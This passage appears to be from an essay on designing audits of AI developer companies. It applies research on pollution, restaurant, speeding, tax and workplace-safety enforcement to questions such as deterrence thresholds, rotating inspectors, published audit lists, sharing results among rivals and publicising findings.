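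They then modelled how owners respond to the scores and simulated extra inspections that raised plants' chance of being inspected by an average of 10 percentage points. For owners with several plants, directing these inspections by plant score reduced the social cost of pollution, as the regulator appears to value it, by 55 per cent compared with spreading them without regard to scores. Directing them by owner score reduced it by 76 per cent.

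Owner scores could help because the regulator can use a violation at one plant to decide where else to look, or because owners know that a violation at one plant will bring inspectors to all their plants. In a simulation, Leisten and Vreugdenhil attribute 8.7 points of the reduction to the regulator's better information and 67.5 to owners' fear of further inspections, though these figures depend on the model of owners' behaviour. An inspector can use better information without telling anyone, but owners respond to the threat of further inspections only if they know the rule and believe that the regulator will follow it. Leisten and Vreugdenhil note that Blundell and colleagues (2020) also found benefits from escalating enforcement against single plants under the federal Clean Air Act.

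An AI developer's models and data centres could be linked in the same way, so that a finding about one leads to audits of the others. The next inspector would then need the file on the whole company, including audits by other agencies. Leisten and Vreugdenhil suggest that Texas could improve its scores by including plants in other states.

A field experiment in India shows what an inspector's judgment can add to a fixed schedule. A state environmental regulator raised inspections to the legal minimum for randomly chosen industrial plants. These plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator found no additional extreme polluters and imposed no additional costly penalties, and average emissions did not fall significantly. By one estimate, the average inspection in the chosen plants cost the plant about half as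 much as an ordinary one, because inspectors using their own discretion were better at finding extreme polluters. The regulator mostly reserved serious penalties for extreme polluters, so extra visits to other plants posed little threat.

### New and returning inspectors in Florida

Knowing a company's past may also make an inspector less thorough. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) examined 426,831 unannounced inspections of Florida restaurants by 358 inspectors. Inspectors reported an average of 9.4 violations on their first visit to a restaurant and 7.4 on later visits. The number dropped sharply on an inspector's second visit, changed little after that, and rose again when a new inspector came.

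Florida changed a restaurant's inspector largely because of where inspectors lived and because of retirements and new hires, not mainly because the restaurant was dirty. The gap remained when Jin and Lee used only the changes that staff turnover could explain. Bribery is also unlikely to explain the gap, because only 1.6 per cent of regular inspections led to fines and a separate branch set the amounts.

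Some of the gap could arise because restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and neglect the rest. After allowing for differences between inspectors, Jin and Lee find that new inspectors report 13 to 18 per cent more violations than their predecessors would have on a second visit. They attribute this mainly to differences in attention. Returning inspectors may sensibly concentrate on areas where they found problems before, or be reluctant to contradict their own earlier reports. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

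If the same thing happened in AI audits, the detection probability would fall. Suppose a new inspector catches 90 per cent of violations, 15 per cent more than a returning one. The returning inspector then catches 78 per cent, and with a fine of 4, the deterrence threshold rises from 0.222 to 0.256. The inspectorate would need 1.5 audits per period for six developers instead of 1.3.

Jin and Lee also simulated assigning inspectors at random within each district, which would raise the share of first visits from 27 to over 80 per cent. Inspectors would report 11 to 18 per cent more violations, depending on the type. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest would have an effect at least 12 times as large. An AI inspectorate that rotates its staff without agreeing on common standards would therefore leave the larger source of variation in place. Neither change guarantees accuracy, since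 a stricter inspector may also report violations that aren't there.

### Reading the file after forming a view

When inspectors were rotated in Florida, the new ones could read the previous report, although it contained little more than a yes or no for each of 55 items. The study supports changing inspectors, but it doesn't show whether the new ones would have found even more without the report.

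Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first judgment one hears, is still a reason to withhold earlier findings for a time. An inspector that has read three clean reports may interpret an ambiguous security log as clean, and one that has read about a violation may interpret the same log as evidence of another. Either way, the new audit adds less independent evidence than someone reading the record would assume.

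The official who decides which developers to audit needs the full file, because the transfer rules depend on it. At first, the auditors need only a description of the company's systems, which would take weeks to reconstruct, and not their predecessors' conclusions. Once they have written down a provisional finding, they can open the file, check whether the company has fixed its earlier problems, and record any change to their finding with the reason for it.

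Where few people have the skills to audit an AI developer, the inspectorate may have to send the same team again. A second reader can then examine the evidence and write an opinion before seeing the team's conclusion or the old reports. If the returning team catches 78 per cent of violations and the second reader catches half of those it missed, the detection probability rises to 89 per cent, almost that of a new inspector. But the second reader sees only the evidence the team collected, which may leave out a log the team didn't request because that part of the company had always been in order.

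When inspectors rotate, the new inspector must receive the developer's record. Otherwise, a developer caught in a violation last year would return to the light group as soon as the inspector changed, and the threat of transfer to the strict group would not deter developers who expected that change.

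## Sharing a small number of audits among many developers

An inspector with complete files on six developers may still have staff for only one or two audits per period. Auditing one developer then leaves fewer audits for the others, and the inspector has to decide how much to tell the developers about which of them it will audit.

### One or two audits for six developers

In the running example, a developer complies if its audit probability is at least 0.222. If an inspector can do one audit per period and picks one of the six developers at random, each is audited with probability 0.167. A violation is then worth 1 − 0.167 × 4.5 = 0.25, so all six violate.

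Now suppose the inspector publishes a list of four developers and announces that it will audit one of them. Each of the four faces a 0.25 probability of being audited and complies. The other two know that they won't be audited and violate. The list raises the number of complying developers from none to four without an extra audit.

With two audits to share among six developers, the inspector should keep all six in the draw. If it draws two at random and keeps their names secret until the visits, each developer has a 0.333 probability of being audited, and all six comply. If it names the two in advance, only those two comply.

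| Audits per period | What the inspector announces | Developers that comply | Inspector's loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any of the six may be next | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | One of four named developers | 4 | 2.3 |
| 1 | The developer it will audit | 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | Any of the six may be next | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | The two developers it will audit | 2 | 4.6 |

An inspector that draws m developers from a pool of k audits each with probability m/k. This deters them only if m/k is at least p*, so the inspector can deter at most m/p* developers, rounded down. With p* = 0.222, one audit can deter four developers (1/0.222 = 4.5) and two can deter nine. The inspector always keeps secret which members of the pool it has drawn. It gains from publishing a restricted pool only when it has too few audits to deter every developer.

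An inspector that overestimates its detection probability may name too many developers. If its audits catch only 78 per cent of violations, as the returning inspector's do, p* is 0.256 and one audit can deter only three developers. A list of four would then deter nobody. With two audits, the inspector could still deter all six.

It could also deter all six developers with an average of just over 1.33 audits per period, by carrying out two in slightly more than a third of periods, chosen by lottery, and one in the rest. This works only if the developers don't know how many audits the current period will have, because one audit can't deter more than four of them.

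Like Friesen's two groups, a published list works only if the inspector can commit to it.

### Concentrating checks on part of a group

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares a teacher setting an exam with police trying to stop speeding. When an exam's few questions could cover any topic, pupils have little reason to study any particular one. Lazear concludes that the teacher should announce exactly what the exam requires if pupils find learning difficult. An AI inspector has the same choice within a single company when one audit can't cover every rule. Naming the rules it will check strengthens compliance with them but gives up compliance with the others.

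Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, work out how police should divide their checks among people who differ in what they gain from an offence. In their opening example, police can check 50 of 100 people. Half of the 100 never offend, and the other half offend unless they are sure the police will catch them. Random checks deter nobody, so the crime rate is 50 per cent. If half of the people have brown eyes and half have blue, and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue, the rate falls to 25 per cent. Eye colour has no connection with crime here, so the whole improvement comes from concentrating the checks.

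Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police rarely need more than two groups. On a graph of the crime rate against the probability of a check, the police can reach any point on the straight line between two points of the curve by dividing people between those two probabilities. Dividing people therefore reduces crime wherever such a line runs below the curve. A third group can't bring the crime rate below the lowest of these lines. When the budget grows, the police should enlarge the closely watched group and leave both groups' probabilities unchanged.

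They also criticise Lazear's scheme for leaving everyone outside the announced group unchecked. A variation on the running example shows why this can be wasteful. Suppose three developers gain 0.5 from a violation and have a threshold of 0.123, while three gain 1.5 and have a threshold of 0.303, but the inspector can't tell which are which. With one audit per period, an even draw deters the three with the smaller gain, and a published list of three deters the three on it. The inspector does better by auditing one developer with probability 0.303 and the other five with probability 0.123 each, which makes 3.5 developers comply on average. If the inspector knew each developer's gain, it could deter five, so learning about the developers would help more here than any improvement in the announcement.

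People must also know which group they are in and be unable to switch. Drivers can't easily avoid a motorway, but an AI company on the audit list might pay an unlisted company to do its risky work. Rotating the list would share the burden more fairly, but companies could then delay risky work until they were off the list.

### Announced radar checks in Belgium

Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory on police records from 2000 to 2003 in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders. The police announced some radar checks through newspapers, radio and the internet. Each announcement named a section of road and a six-hour window, but not the direction of traffic or the position of the machine. A driver's chance of passing a working radar was 20 to 24 per cent during an announced window and 0.8 to 1.7 per cent otherwise.

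An announcement reduced the share of drivers speeding by an estimated 5 to 15.5 per cent on one motorway and 8 to 9.6 per cent on another, after allowing for traffic, time of day and season. On a third, shorter road, the estimated fall was too small to distinguish from zero. The police set the schedule at least a month ahead and rotated it almost mechanically, so they were probably not choosing days when people would have driven more slowly anyway.

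On the second motorway, the chance of a check rose about fifteenfold, but more than nine in ten of the drivers who would have sped still did. Many may not have heard the announcement, whereas an AI developer would presumably read a notice that named it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every developer will comply as soon as its audit probability passes a calculated threshold.

The police budget also grew during the study, which allowed a second test. The police could issue more than twice as many tickets in 2002 as in 2000. On the second motorway, the chance of a check within an announced window stayed at about 25 per cent, as the theory predicts, even though announced checks rose from 66 to 337 a year. The chance of an unannounced check there roughly doubled, which the theory doesn't predict, but it remained below 3 per cent.

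### Ranking developers whose violations are visible

The m/p* limit applies when the inspector must use an audit to learn whether a developer complied. Some violations, such as failing to file a safety report on time, are visible without an audit. The inspector then needs staff only to bring cases against developers that haven't filed.

Suppose each of six developers gains 1 by not filing, or loses 4 if the inspector brings a case against it. The inspector can bring one case per period, against a non-filer chosen at random. When k developers don't file, each of them expects 1 − 5/k. If the other five file, the sixth does too, because it would otherwise expect −4. But if nobody files, each developer expects 0.17 and has no reason to file. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the same inspector could face full compliance or none.

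*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) shows how a published ranking removes the bad outcome. The inspector announces that it will bring its case against the highest-ranked developer that hasn't filed. The first developer files because it would otherwise certainly face a case. The second expects the first to file, which would leave the second next in line, so it files too. The same reasoning continues to the sixth, and the inspector never has to bring a case.

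In laboratory experiments, people rarely follow such reasoning for more than two or three steps. Kapon and colleagues therefore propose telling each party its current position and updating it as those ahead of it comply. The sixth developer then needs only to see that the other five have filed.

They tested a version of this with a district of Lima in 2021, on 13,432 people who were late with their property taxes. The scarce resource was garnishment, the legal seizure of money from a bank account. In the control group, the district followed its usual practice of warning most debtors, waiting, and then acting mainly against those who owed most. In the other group, it ranked debtors by the tax it expected to collect relative to the enforcement capacity it expected to use. The top 400 had about six weeks to pay before garnishment, the next 400 had twelve, and the rest received no deadline. As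 people paid, those ranked below them moved up.

The city garnished almost the same number of people with the ranking (533) as without it (531). Over five months it collected 9.2 per cent more tax under the ranking, or 7.5 per cent more after a correction for a few large payments. The threat to the top group greatly increased payment, while the twelve-week deadline increased it only slightly. Placement in the lowest group slightly reduced payment, a drawback similar to that of leaving developers off a published audit list.

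People also took time to pay, which is a reason to threaten more of them at once than the city could garnish. In one of Kapon and colleagues' examples, a city can garnish 20 people every ten days. If it threatens 20 at a time and all of them pay, it collects from 100 people in fifty days. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60 per cent pay, it collects from 150 in the same period and can still garnish everyone who refuses. An AI inspector could use this approach for developers with overdue reports or known problems they haven't fixed.

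Ranking doesn't help with hidden violations. The inspector would have to audit the first developer in the ranking to find out whether it complied, and this would use up the audit even if it had. Publishing the ranking would therefore amount to naming the next developer to audit, which would deter only that developer.

### When the year's audits run out

In Dresher's game, a single developer counts the audits it receives. Developers that share an inspector can also count one another's audits, and once they know the inspector has used all its audits for the year, none of them can be audited until the next year.

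Suppose the inspector has six audits a year, an average of 1.5 per quarter. If it selects each of the six developers for audit independently with probability 0.25 every quarter, it will have no audits left for the fourth quarter in 28 per cent of years. In another 20 per cent it will have only one left, too few to deter all six.

The simplest remedy is to carry out two audits every quarter. The inspector can then let everyone count the audits, because each quarter starts with a new draw, but it needs eight a year. It could instead keep its original plan and hold two audits in reserve for the fourth quarter. It would use about 0.8 of the reserve audits a year on average, so this plan is cheaper than eight audits a year if the inspector can return unused money or spend it on something else. The reserve would sometimes be too small, since the original six audits are used up by midyear in 5 per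 cent of years.

A third remedy needs only the six audits. The inspector plans two audits in each of two quarters and one in each of the other two, and chooses the order of the quarters by lottery. The developers know the plan but not the order, and each sees only its own visits. At the start of the year, each developer expects a 0.25 probability of being audited in any given quarter. A visit makes it more likely that the inspector has already used one of its two-audit quarters, so the expected probability for later quarters falls to 0.241 after a visit in the first quarter and 0.231 after visits in the first two. After visits in the first three it is 0.222, which is still just enough for the developer to comply, so all six developers comply throughout the year.

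If the developers could see the running total, they could sometimes work out how many audits were left. In half of all years they would know that only one audit remained for the fourth quarter, and in a sixth of years they would know the same about the third. With even draws, there would be four violations a year on average. The inspector should therefore publish the quarterly totals only after the year has ended. It can deposit the plan with an outside body beforehand to prove later that it followed the plan. If the six companies are likely to tell each other about their audits, two audits every quarter is the safer choice.

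Hiding the order of the quarters can work even if developers know their average risk. By contrast, a police strategy that Eeckhout and colleagues attribute to the criminologist Lawrence Sherman depends on people misjudging that risk. He recommended well-publicised crackdowns followed by secret reductions in policing, and warned that the bluff could stop working if overused.

The Belgian police also had a yearly budget that limited how many tickets they could issue. They left their radar machines unused on some days to avoid exceeding it. Checks were more frequent in December than in other months, so the police apparently weren't running out of tickets before the end of the year. On days with an announced check, they kept one of their two machines available for an unannounced check.

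A budget for issuing speeding tickets also lasts longer when fewer people speed. An AI audit budget may likewise last longer when more developers comply, if pursuing a finding takes much more staff time than closing a clean audit. An inspector that picks a developer from a list of six violators will have a finding to pursue after nine audits in ten, while one that picks from a list of four complying developers will have none.

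### Applying results from large populations

Much of the research on inspection concerns thousands of taxpayers or drivers. The deterrence threshold also applies to a group of six AI developers, because it depends only on a single developer's payoffs and audit probability. The m/p* rule applies too, although rounding matters more when the numbers are small.

Other results depend on the size of the population. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) models one inspector and many parties that can each choose how seriously to violate. In a mean-field model, each party reacts to the overall distribution of violations, not to particular rivals. The paper solves the model for an infinite population and shows that the solution is approximately an equilibrium for a finite one. The most anyone could gain by departing from it shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is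 the number of parties, so the possible error is about a hundred times larger for six developers than for 600.

The large-population model treats each party as negligible to the inspector. One additional violator among 600 developers raises the violation rate by only 0.17 percentage points, which hardly affects the inspector's effort, but one among six raises it by 17 points. A developer that expects the inspector to react to its violation has an additional reason to comply, which the model leaves out.

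The model also assumes that the inspector spreads its effort evenly, which deters nobody when six developers share one audit. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a game by Avenhaus and Kilgour in which one inspector divides its effort between two parties. The inspector should concentrate on one party, chosen at random, if doubling the effort more than doubles the chance of detection, but should divide its effort if additional effort brings diminishing returns, as Kolokoltsov and Yang assume. AI auditors may need weeks to gain access and learn a company's systems before they can find much, which favours one thorough audit over several brief ones.

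Chance matters less when there are many developers. With 600 developers and 600 audits a year, independent draws would use about 450 audits in the first three quarters and almost never more than 510. The inspector would have plenty left for the fourth quarter, whereas the inspector of six developers runs out in 28 per cent of years.

Kapon and colleagues likewise rely on a large population when some parties are unable to comply, because the number of such parties is then predictable. If six developers each have a 10 per cent chance of being unable to file a report, there is an 11 per cent chance that at least two can't file, which is too many for an inspector who can bring only one case. The ranking still works in this example. The developer ranked sixth would face the case only if the five ahead of it all filed, a 59 per cent chance, so not filing would be worth −1.95 to it. It would stop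 filing only if each of the others had more than about a 28 per cent chance of being unable to file.

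## Whether developers should see one another's audit results

When an inspector of six developers can bring only one case over missing reports, each developer's best choice depends on what the other five do. If developers can also see how the inspector treated their rivals, a case against one company can change how all the others behave.

Sharing results has two effects. Developers learn from their rivals' cases how strict the inspector is. The inspector may also act differently because it knows that five other companies will see what it does in each case. If a computer audited at a fixed rate instead, only the first effect would occur.

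### What five developers learn from the sixth

Suppose developers think the inspector is equally likely to be strict or lax. A strict inspector audits each developer with probability 0.45 per period and a lax one with probability 0.05, so each developer expects an audit with probability 0.25. This is above the deterrence threshold of 0.222, so developers do better by complying.

One developer violates the rule anyway, perhaps by mistake, and no sanction follows. In the running example, audits find 90 per cent of violations, so a violation goes undetected with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.595 under a strict inspector and 0.955 under a lax one. A developer that hears about the unpunished violation believes that the inspector is strict with probability 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.955) = 0.38. It therefore expects an audit with probability 0.20, so violating becomes slightly better than complying.

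| What the other five developers see | Probability that the inspector is strict | Audit probability they expect | Do they comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.25 | Yes |
| A violation and a sanction | 0.90 | 0.41 | Yes |
| A violation and no sanction | 0.38 | 0.20 | No |
| The same, and clean audits of two of the five | 0.91 | 0.41 | Yes |
| The same, and no audits of the five | 0.04 | 0.07 | No |

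When a violation goes undetected, the inspector loses one developer's compliance if only the violator knows, but all six developers' compliance if they all know. A strict inspector misses a single violation 60 per cent of the time.

When audits miss a violation, rivals hear about it from a newspaper or a former employee, so the inspector can't stop the news by keeping its audit records secret. But it can publish the audits it did carry out. A strict inspector has a 74 per cent chance of auditing at least two of the other five developers in the same period, which is enough to restore their compliance.

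### Letting a rival go first

Developers may also break a rule to find out whether the inspector enforces it. In the earlier example of filing safety reports, a developer gains 1 by not filing and loses 4 if it faces a case. Suppose developers believe with probability 0.3 that the inspector always brings a case and with probability 0.7 that it never does.

In a single period, not filing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so every developer files. With two periods, a developer that gets away with not filing in the first can safely skip filing in the second. The second period adds 0.7 on average, which raises the total to 0.2 and makes it worthwhile to test whether not filing is safe. If each developer sees only its own case, all six run this test.

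If developers can see one another's cases, a developer does better by letting a rival test whether the inspector punishes missing reports. The developer files in the first period and stops filing in the second if the rival went unpunished. This gives it a payoff of 0.7, compared with 0.2 for running the test itself. In one equilibrium, therefore, one developer tests the inspector while the other five wait, and the average number of missing reports over the two periods falls from 10.2 to 5.2.

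In another equilibrium, the developers haven't settled who goes first, and each runs the test with a probability of 6.5 per cent. There is a 67 per cent chance that nobody runs it, in which case all six file in both periods. The average number of missing reports falls to 1.8.

Sharing results reduces misconduct here mainly because one developer's test of the inspector informs all six, so the others don't run their own. But if the inspector is lax, all six also learn that from a single test.

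### An inspector with a reputation to protect

In that example, the inspector's response was fixed. *Peer Learning, Enforcement, and Reputation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) lets the regulator choose its response. The model has two periods. Firms misbehave to test how willing the regulator is to enforce the rules, and the regulator tries to build a reputation for strictness. It can't commit to a policy, so it does what serves it best at each point. Firms see one another's misconduct and the regulator's response to it in the transparent setting, but see neither in the opaque one.

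The article's abstract gives the results without the derivation. In the transparent setting, firms learn from one another's cases, and the regulator's concern for its reputation also creates what Chen and colleagues call enforcement externalities between firms. When that concern is strong, the externalities are negative and outweigh the effect of the information, so transparency encourages misconduct. Otherwise, both effects are positive and deter misconduct. A strong reputation always benefits the regulator in the opaque setting but often works against it in the transparent one.

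A simple example, which is not their model, shows how such a reversal can arise. Six developers again have to file reports. The inspector can bring any number of cases. It loses 0.5 for each case it brings, and 1 in the next period for every developer that doesn't file then. Developers file their next report if they have seen the inspector bring a case, but not if they have only seen it let offenders off.

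An inspector with a discount factor of 0.8 cares a lot about its reputation. If results are private, it has to convince each offender separately. Bringing a case lowers its payoff by 0.5 but secures compliance with a present value of 0.8, so it brings a case against every offender, and all six developers file. If results are shared, one case convinces everybody, so the inspector brings only one. Either everyone files or nobody does, as in the earlier example with a single case.

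With a discount factor of 0.2, one developer's compliance is worth 0.2 to the inspector today, and six developers' is worth 1.2. The inspector would therefore spend 0.5 to convince six developers but not to convince one.

| Inspector's discount factor | Results private | Results shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A case against every offender, so everyone files | One case, so either everyone files or nobody does |
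| 0.2 | No cases, so nobody files | One case, so either everyone files or nobody does |

Sharing audit results among developers therefore puts compliance at risk under the inspector that cares more about its reputation, but makes compliance possible under the one that cares less.

The same reasoning suggests why an inspector's reputation for strictness might backfire when developers can see one another's audit results. If results are private, a developer that thinks the inspector is strict has less reason to test it, and no rival's experience can change its mind. When results are shared, being strict in one visible case may be enough to protect the inspector's reputation with every developer, and developers that understand this can expect leniency in the remaining cases.

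The example assumes that one case convinces developers even when they can see that five offenders went unpunished. If they count those offenders too, the inspector has to bring more cases to keep its reputation, so sharing results makes it stricter. The inspector could also remove the outcome in which nobody files by announcing in advance which offender would face the single case, as in the Lima tax ranking. An inspector that must by law sanction every violation it finds can't choose to bring fewer cases, so sharing its results is much less of a risk.

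### Fines for water pollution

The best-known field evidence on learning from other firms' sanctions comes from American paper mills. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, found that the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds in the year after an additional fine for water pollution. The effect on other plants in the state was almost as strong as the effect on the fined plant.

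Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation, since plants in the same state could learn from the fine how strict their regulator was. Earlier studies had measured only the fined plant's response, so in a state with ten mills they would have missed any effect on the other nine.

The two-thirds reduction is from an already low violation rate, since roughly 98 per cent of plants complied with their limits on suspended solids, one of the main pollutants. A fine that cuts a 2 per cent violation rate by two-thirds prevents a little over one violation per hundred plants. That may still matter a great deal, because Shimshack and Ward conclude that a relatively small additional investment in enforcement could improve water quality by a surprisingly large amount.

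American water permits require plants to report their own discharges. A mill that exceeded its limit could therefore assume that the regulator would find out, but it didn't know whether it would be fined. The mill's situation is closer to the example of the missing safety reports than to a hidden violation by an AI developer. When a developer is fined for a hidden violation, rivals also learn that the inspector can find such violations, so the fine could have a larger effect. But rivals will hear of such fines less often.

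The result is also harder to interpret than one from a randomised experiment. Regulators choose when to impose fines, and a state that starts fining polluters may also become stricter in other ways that plants notice, such as visiting more often. In that case, some of the fall in violations would have happened even if nobody had heard about the fine. The Brazilian audits, which also deterred corruption in neighbouring municipalities, avoid this problem because a lottery decided where they took place.

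### Chinese companies that saw a peer punished

If rivals only drew conclusions about the regulator, those with the same information should react similarly. D'Acunto, Weber and Xie (2023), in *Punish One, Teach A Hundred*, tested this with listed Chinese companies. The authorities had punished some state-owned companies for fraudulent loan guarantees, which are promises to repay somebody else's debt. The punishments were public, so every listed company could know about them.

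The study compared the punished company's peers, meaning companies in the same place or industry, with other companies, and state-owned companies with the rest. State-owned peers reduced their loan guarantees more than other state-owned companies did, and more than peers that weren't state-owned. The reaction was stronger where the chief executive had more reason to worry about their career, or where reducing guarantees cost the company less.

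D'Acunto and colleagues suggest that managers may overreact to punishments that are especially vivid to them. Part of the difference may have a more ordinary explanation, which is that companies can learn more about their own risk when the punished company is similar and answers to the same officials. Loan guarantees are also not inherently fraudulent, so the companies may have given up some legitimate guarantees along with the fraudulent ones.

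For AI developers, the study suggests that a sanction's effect on rivals depends on whether they recognise their own situation in it. A company that sells a chatbot to the public may learn little when a company that sells only to governments is fined for protecting its unpublished weights poorly. If the inspector tells rivals which rule the company broke and in what kind of system, more of them will see that the case concerns them. Overreaction would do harm here too, because a developer might withdraw a useful product that broke no rule.

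### How inspectors act when others are watching

Evidence about inspectors is rarer, and most of it concerns audiences other than rival firms. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (2026) describes a study of a scandal at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Less than 1 per cent of its staff were involved. Their misconduct was personal and had no obvious connection with their ability to enforce the law, and the agency dismissed none of them.

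Its enforcement nevertheless changed almost immediately. Regional offices implicated in the scandal briefly investigated more intensively and also took more enforcement actions over companies' accounts. The CLS Blue Sky Blog attributes part of the response to closer scrutiny from their overseers, not to a wish to impress the public.

This supports the assumption that an inspector treats cases differently when its reputation is at stake. Here the agency became stricter, and there was no sign that it saved effort by making an example of one company. But the scandal had damaged its reputation, while the danger in the transparent setting comes from a reputation that is already strong. The companies under investigation also had nothing to do with the scandal, and the post cites earlier research linking investigations to a median loss of about 10 per cent in share value.

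The same agency began publishing its comment letters, which question companies about their financial reports. Duro reports in *The Effect of Enforcement Transparency* that the letters had little effect on companies' reporting before they were made public, and that they appear to have been effective afterwards. The improvement can't be credited to rivals alone, because publication also let investors read the letters and exposed the agency's own work to criticism. Still, the result suggests that a regulator whose private warnings achieve little should consider letting others see them.

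### Collusion, copying and trade secrets

Developers could use shared results to agree on low compliance. If the inspector can bring only one case over missing reports, the six developers gain from not filing only if none of them files. If one files, each of the other five has a one-in-five chance of facing a case and gains nothing on average. If two file, each of the other four loses 0.25 on average. A list of who filed would let them check whether anyone had broken the agreement.

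The inspector can prevent developers from jointly refusing to file by bringing more cases. If it can bring two per period, not filing is worth −0.67 even when all six developers take part, so they have no reason to agree to it. Secrecy would be a weaker defence, because developers that want to cooperate can tell one another whether they filed. When violations are hidden and audits are random, violating together doesn't make developers safer, since each one's audit probability stays the same however many others violate.

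Rivals can also copy conduct that the inspector has allowed. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that look for profitable behaviour close to the legal limit and copy successful competitors. In the simulation, copying becomes more likely as rules become easier for a computer to apply. The model assumes that firms copy one another, and its numbers don't come from a real industry, so the paper illustrates the risk but doesn't measure it. An inspector of AI developers would create a similar risk if it shared exactly how close a company came to a limit while still passing.

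Detailed audit results could expose trade secrets. A report on a company's security might describe how it stores its weights, and a report on its safety tests might reveal what an unreleased model can do. Rivals can judge how strict the inspector is just from knowing which rule was at issue, whether the inspector found a violation, and what sanction followed. The inspector can share these facts and keep the technical evidence between itself and the audited company, although the name of the rule may sometimes reveal what the company is working on.

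### Pooled results from six developers

Companies that object to being named may ask the inspector to pool the results, for example by reporting that it audited five companies in the past year and found one violation. Pooling works well in a large industry, because rivals who learn that one of 600 companies broke a rule can tell almost nothing about which one it was.

Each of the six developers can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates. An unexplained product delay or a sudden change of security staff may be enough to identify the company. Pooling findings over a full year helps little because there are so few. At the mixed-equilibrium rates in the running example, the inspector finds an average of 0.8 violations over four periods. The total is zero in 44 per cent of such years and one in another 37 per cent.

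To collect four findings on average, the inspector would have to pool five years of results. By then, its staff and budget may have changed so much that the total is a poor guide to how strict it is now. It could instead pool its results with those of inspectors in other countries, but developers would then learn about the average strictness of several inspectors, not the one they face.

Anonymity also does not hide the fact that an inspector is lax. In the example of the strict and lax inspectors, the other five developers change their beliefs because a violation went unpunished, whichever company committed it. Anonymity can, however, weaken the useful effect of a sanction, since the Chinese companies reacted most when companies like themselves were punished. An inspector with six developers should therefore assume, when choosing which facts to share, that rivals will work out whom they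 concern.

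## What to publish, and how soon

An inspector that shares a finding with six developers is unlikely to keep it from the press for long, so it must also decide what to tell the public and when. Rivals use a finding to judge how strict the inspector is. Customers, investors and employees can penalize the developer for the violation by taking their business, money or labour elsewhere.

### Publicity as a penalty

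In the running example, the developer's penalty f for a detected violation is 4. If the inspector publishes its findings and publication adds 2 to the penalty through lost customers, investors and staff, f rises to 6 and the deterrence threshold falls from 0.222 to 1 / (0.9 × 7) = 0.159. An inspector that picks one of six developers at random audits each with probability 0.167, so a single audit now deters all six. Without publication, one audit could deter at most four, and only if the inspector named those four in advance.

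One audit deters all six developers only if each developer's loss from publicity is at least 1.67. If the loss is 1.5, the threshold is 0.171 and the same random audit deters none of them. The inspector can set the fine but has to estimate how the public will react, so it may not know whether one audit is enough.

Publicity can also reward compliance. If a published clean audit is worth b to a developer, a violator loses b whenever an audit catches it, so b adds to the penalty. A developer that gains 1 from a clean audit and loses an extra 1 from a published violation therefore has the same threshold as one that gains nothing from a clean audit and loses an extra 2 from a published violation.

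All this assumes that the inspector can commit to its audit rate. Without commitment, publicity helps only if it changes the inspector's own payoffs. For example, if public credit for detections raised r from 1 to 1.5, the violation rate would fall from 0.167 to 0.133.

The added penalty from publicity is weak when customers have few alternatives. A business that has built its software around one developer's model may stay with that developer after a bad audit, especially if the other developers' records look no better. Suppose the added penalty is 2 if every customer reacts and proportionately less if fewer do. One audit then deters all six developers only if at least five in six customers react.

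Findings that most readers can't interpret have a similar effect. Readers who can't tell whether a gap in a company's security log is trivial or dangerous may ignore it either way. Customers may also care little about a violation that endangers strangers. A diner avoids a dirty restaurant to protect his own health, but a company that uses a chatbot to answer letters isn't at much risk if the same model helps somebody else build a weapon.

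### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a common rule for publicising violations. Its regional offices would issue a press release when the fines from an inspection passed $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. Workplaces with fines just above and just below the cutoff had committed similar violations, but those above it were much more likely to appear in the local news.

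An earlier draft, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), describes the design in detail. OSHA didn't announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just below it. Its offices also applied the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points. When measuring compliance at nearby workplaces, Johnson left out inspections that followed an accident or complaint, because a press release might prompt more complaints.

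After a press release, other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations. They also had fewer injuries, which makes it less likely that employers had merely learned to hide violations. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that a typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 per cent. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. The draft gave a figure of 40 or more, so the comparison depends heavily on the method of calculation.

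Employers might have reacted because they feared publicity or because they learned that OSHA was stricter than they had thought. Compliance improved only where unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself had a union. This suggests that employers feared publicity, since employers everywhere should have learned about OSHA's strictness. Workers who can bargain can use a press release to demand safer conditions. But places with strong unions differ in other ways too, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison at the cutoff.

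The figure of 210 inspections is a poor guide for AI audits. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1 per cent of workplaces a year, and many managers may have thought little about the agency until a nearby workplace appeared in the newspaper. Six AI developers already follow one another's troubles closely. The finding about unions probably applies better to AI audits, because publicity works only when its audience can act on it. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, which may give them leverage similar to a union's.

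*Can Regulatory Shaming Amplify the Enforcement Deterrence?* (Huang, 2023) summarises a follow-up study in which companies with workplaces near a publicised one hired more safety staff but also committed more, and more serious, environmental violations. This shift was stronger among companies that were short of money. If an AI inspector publishes only its security findings, developers could likewise take less care over testing.

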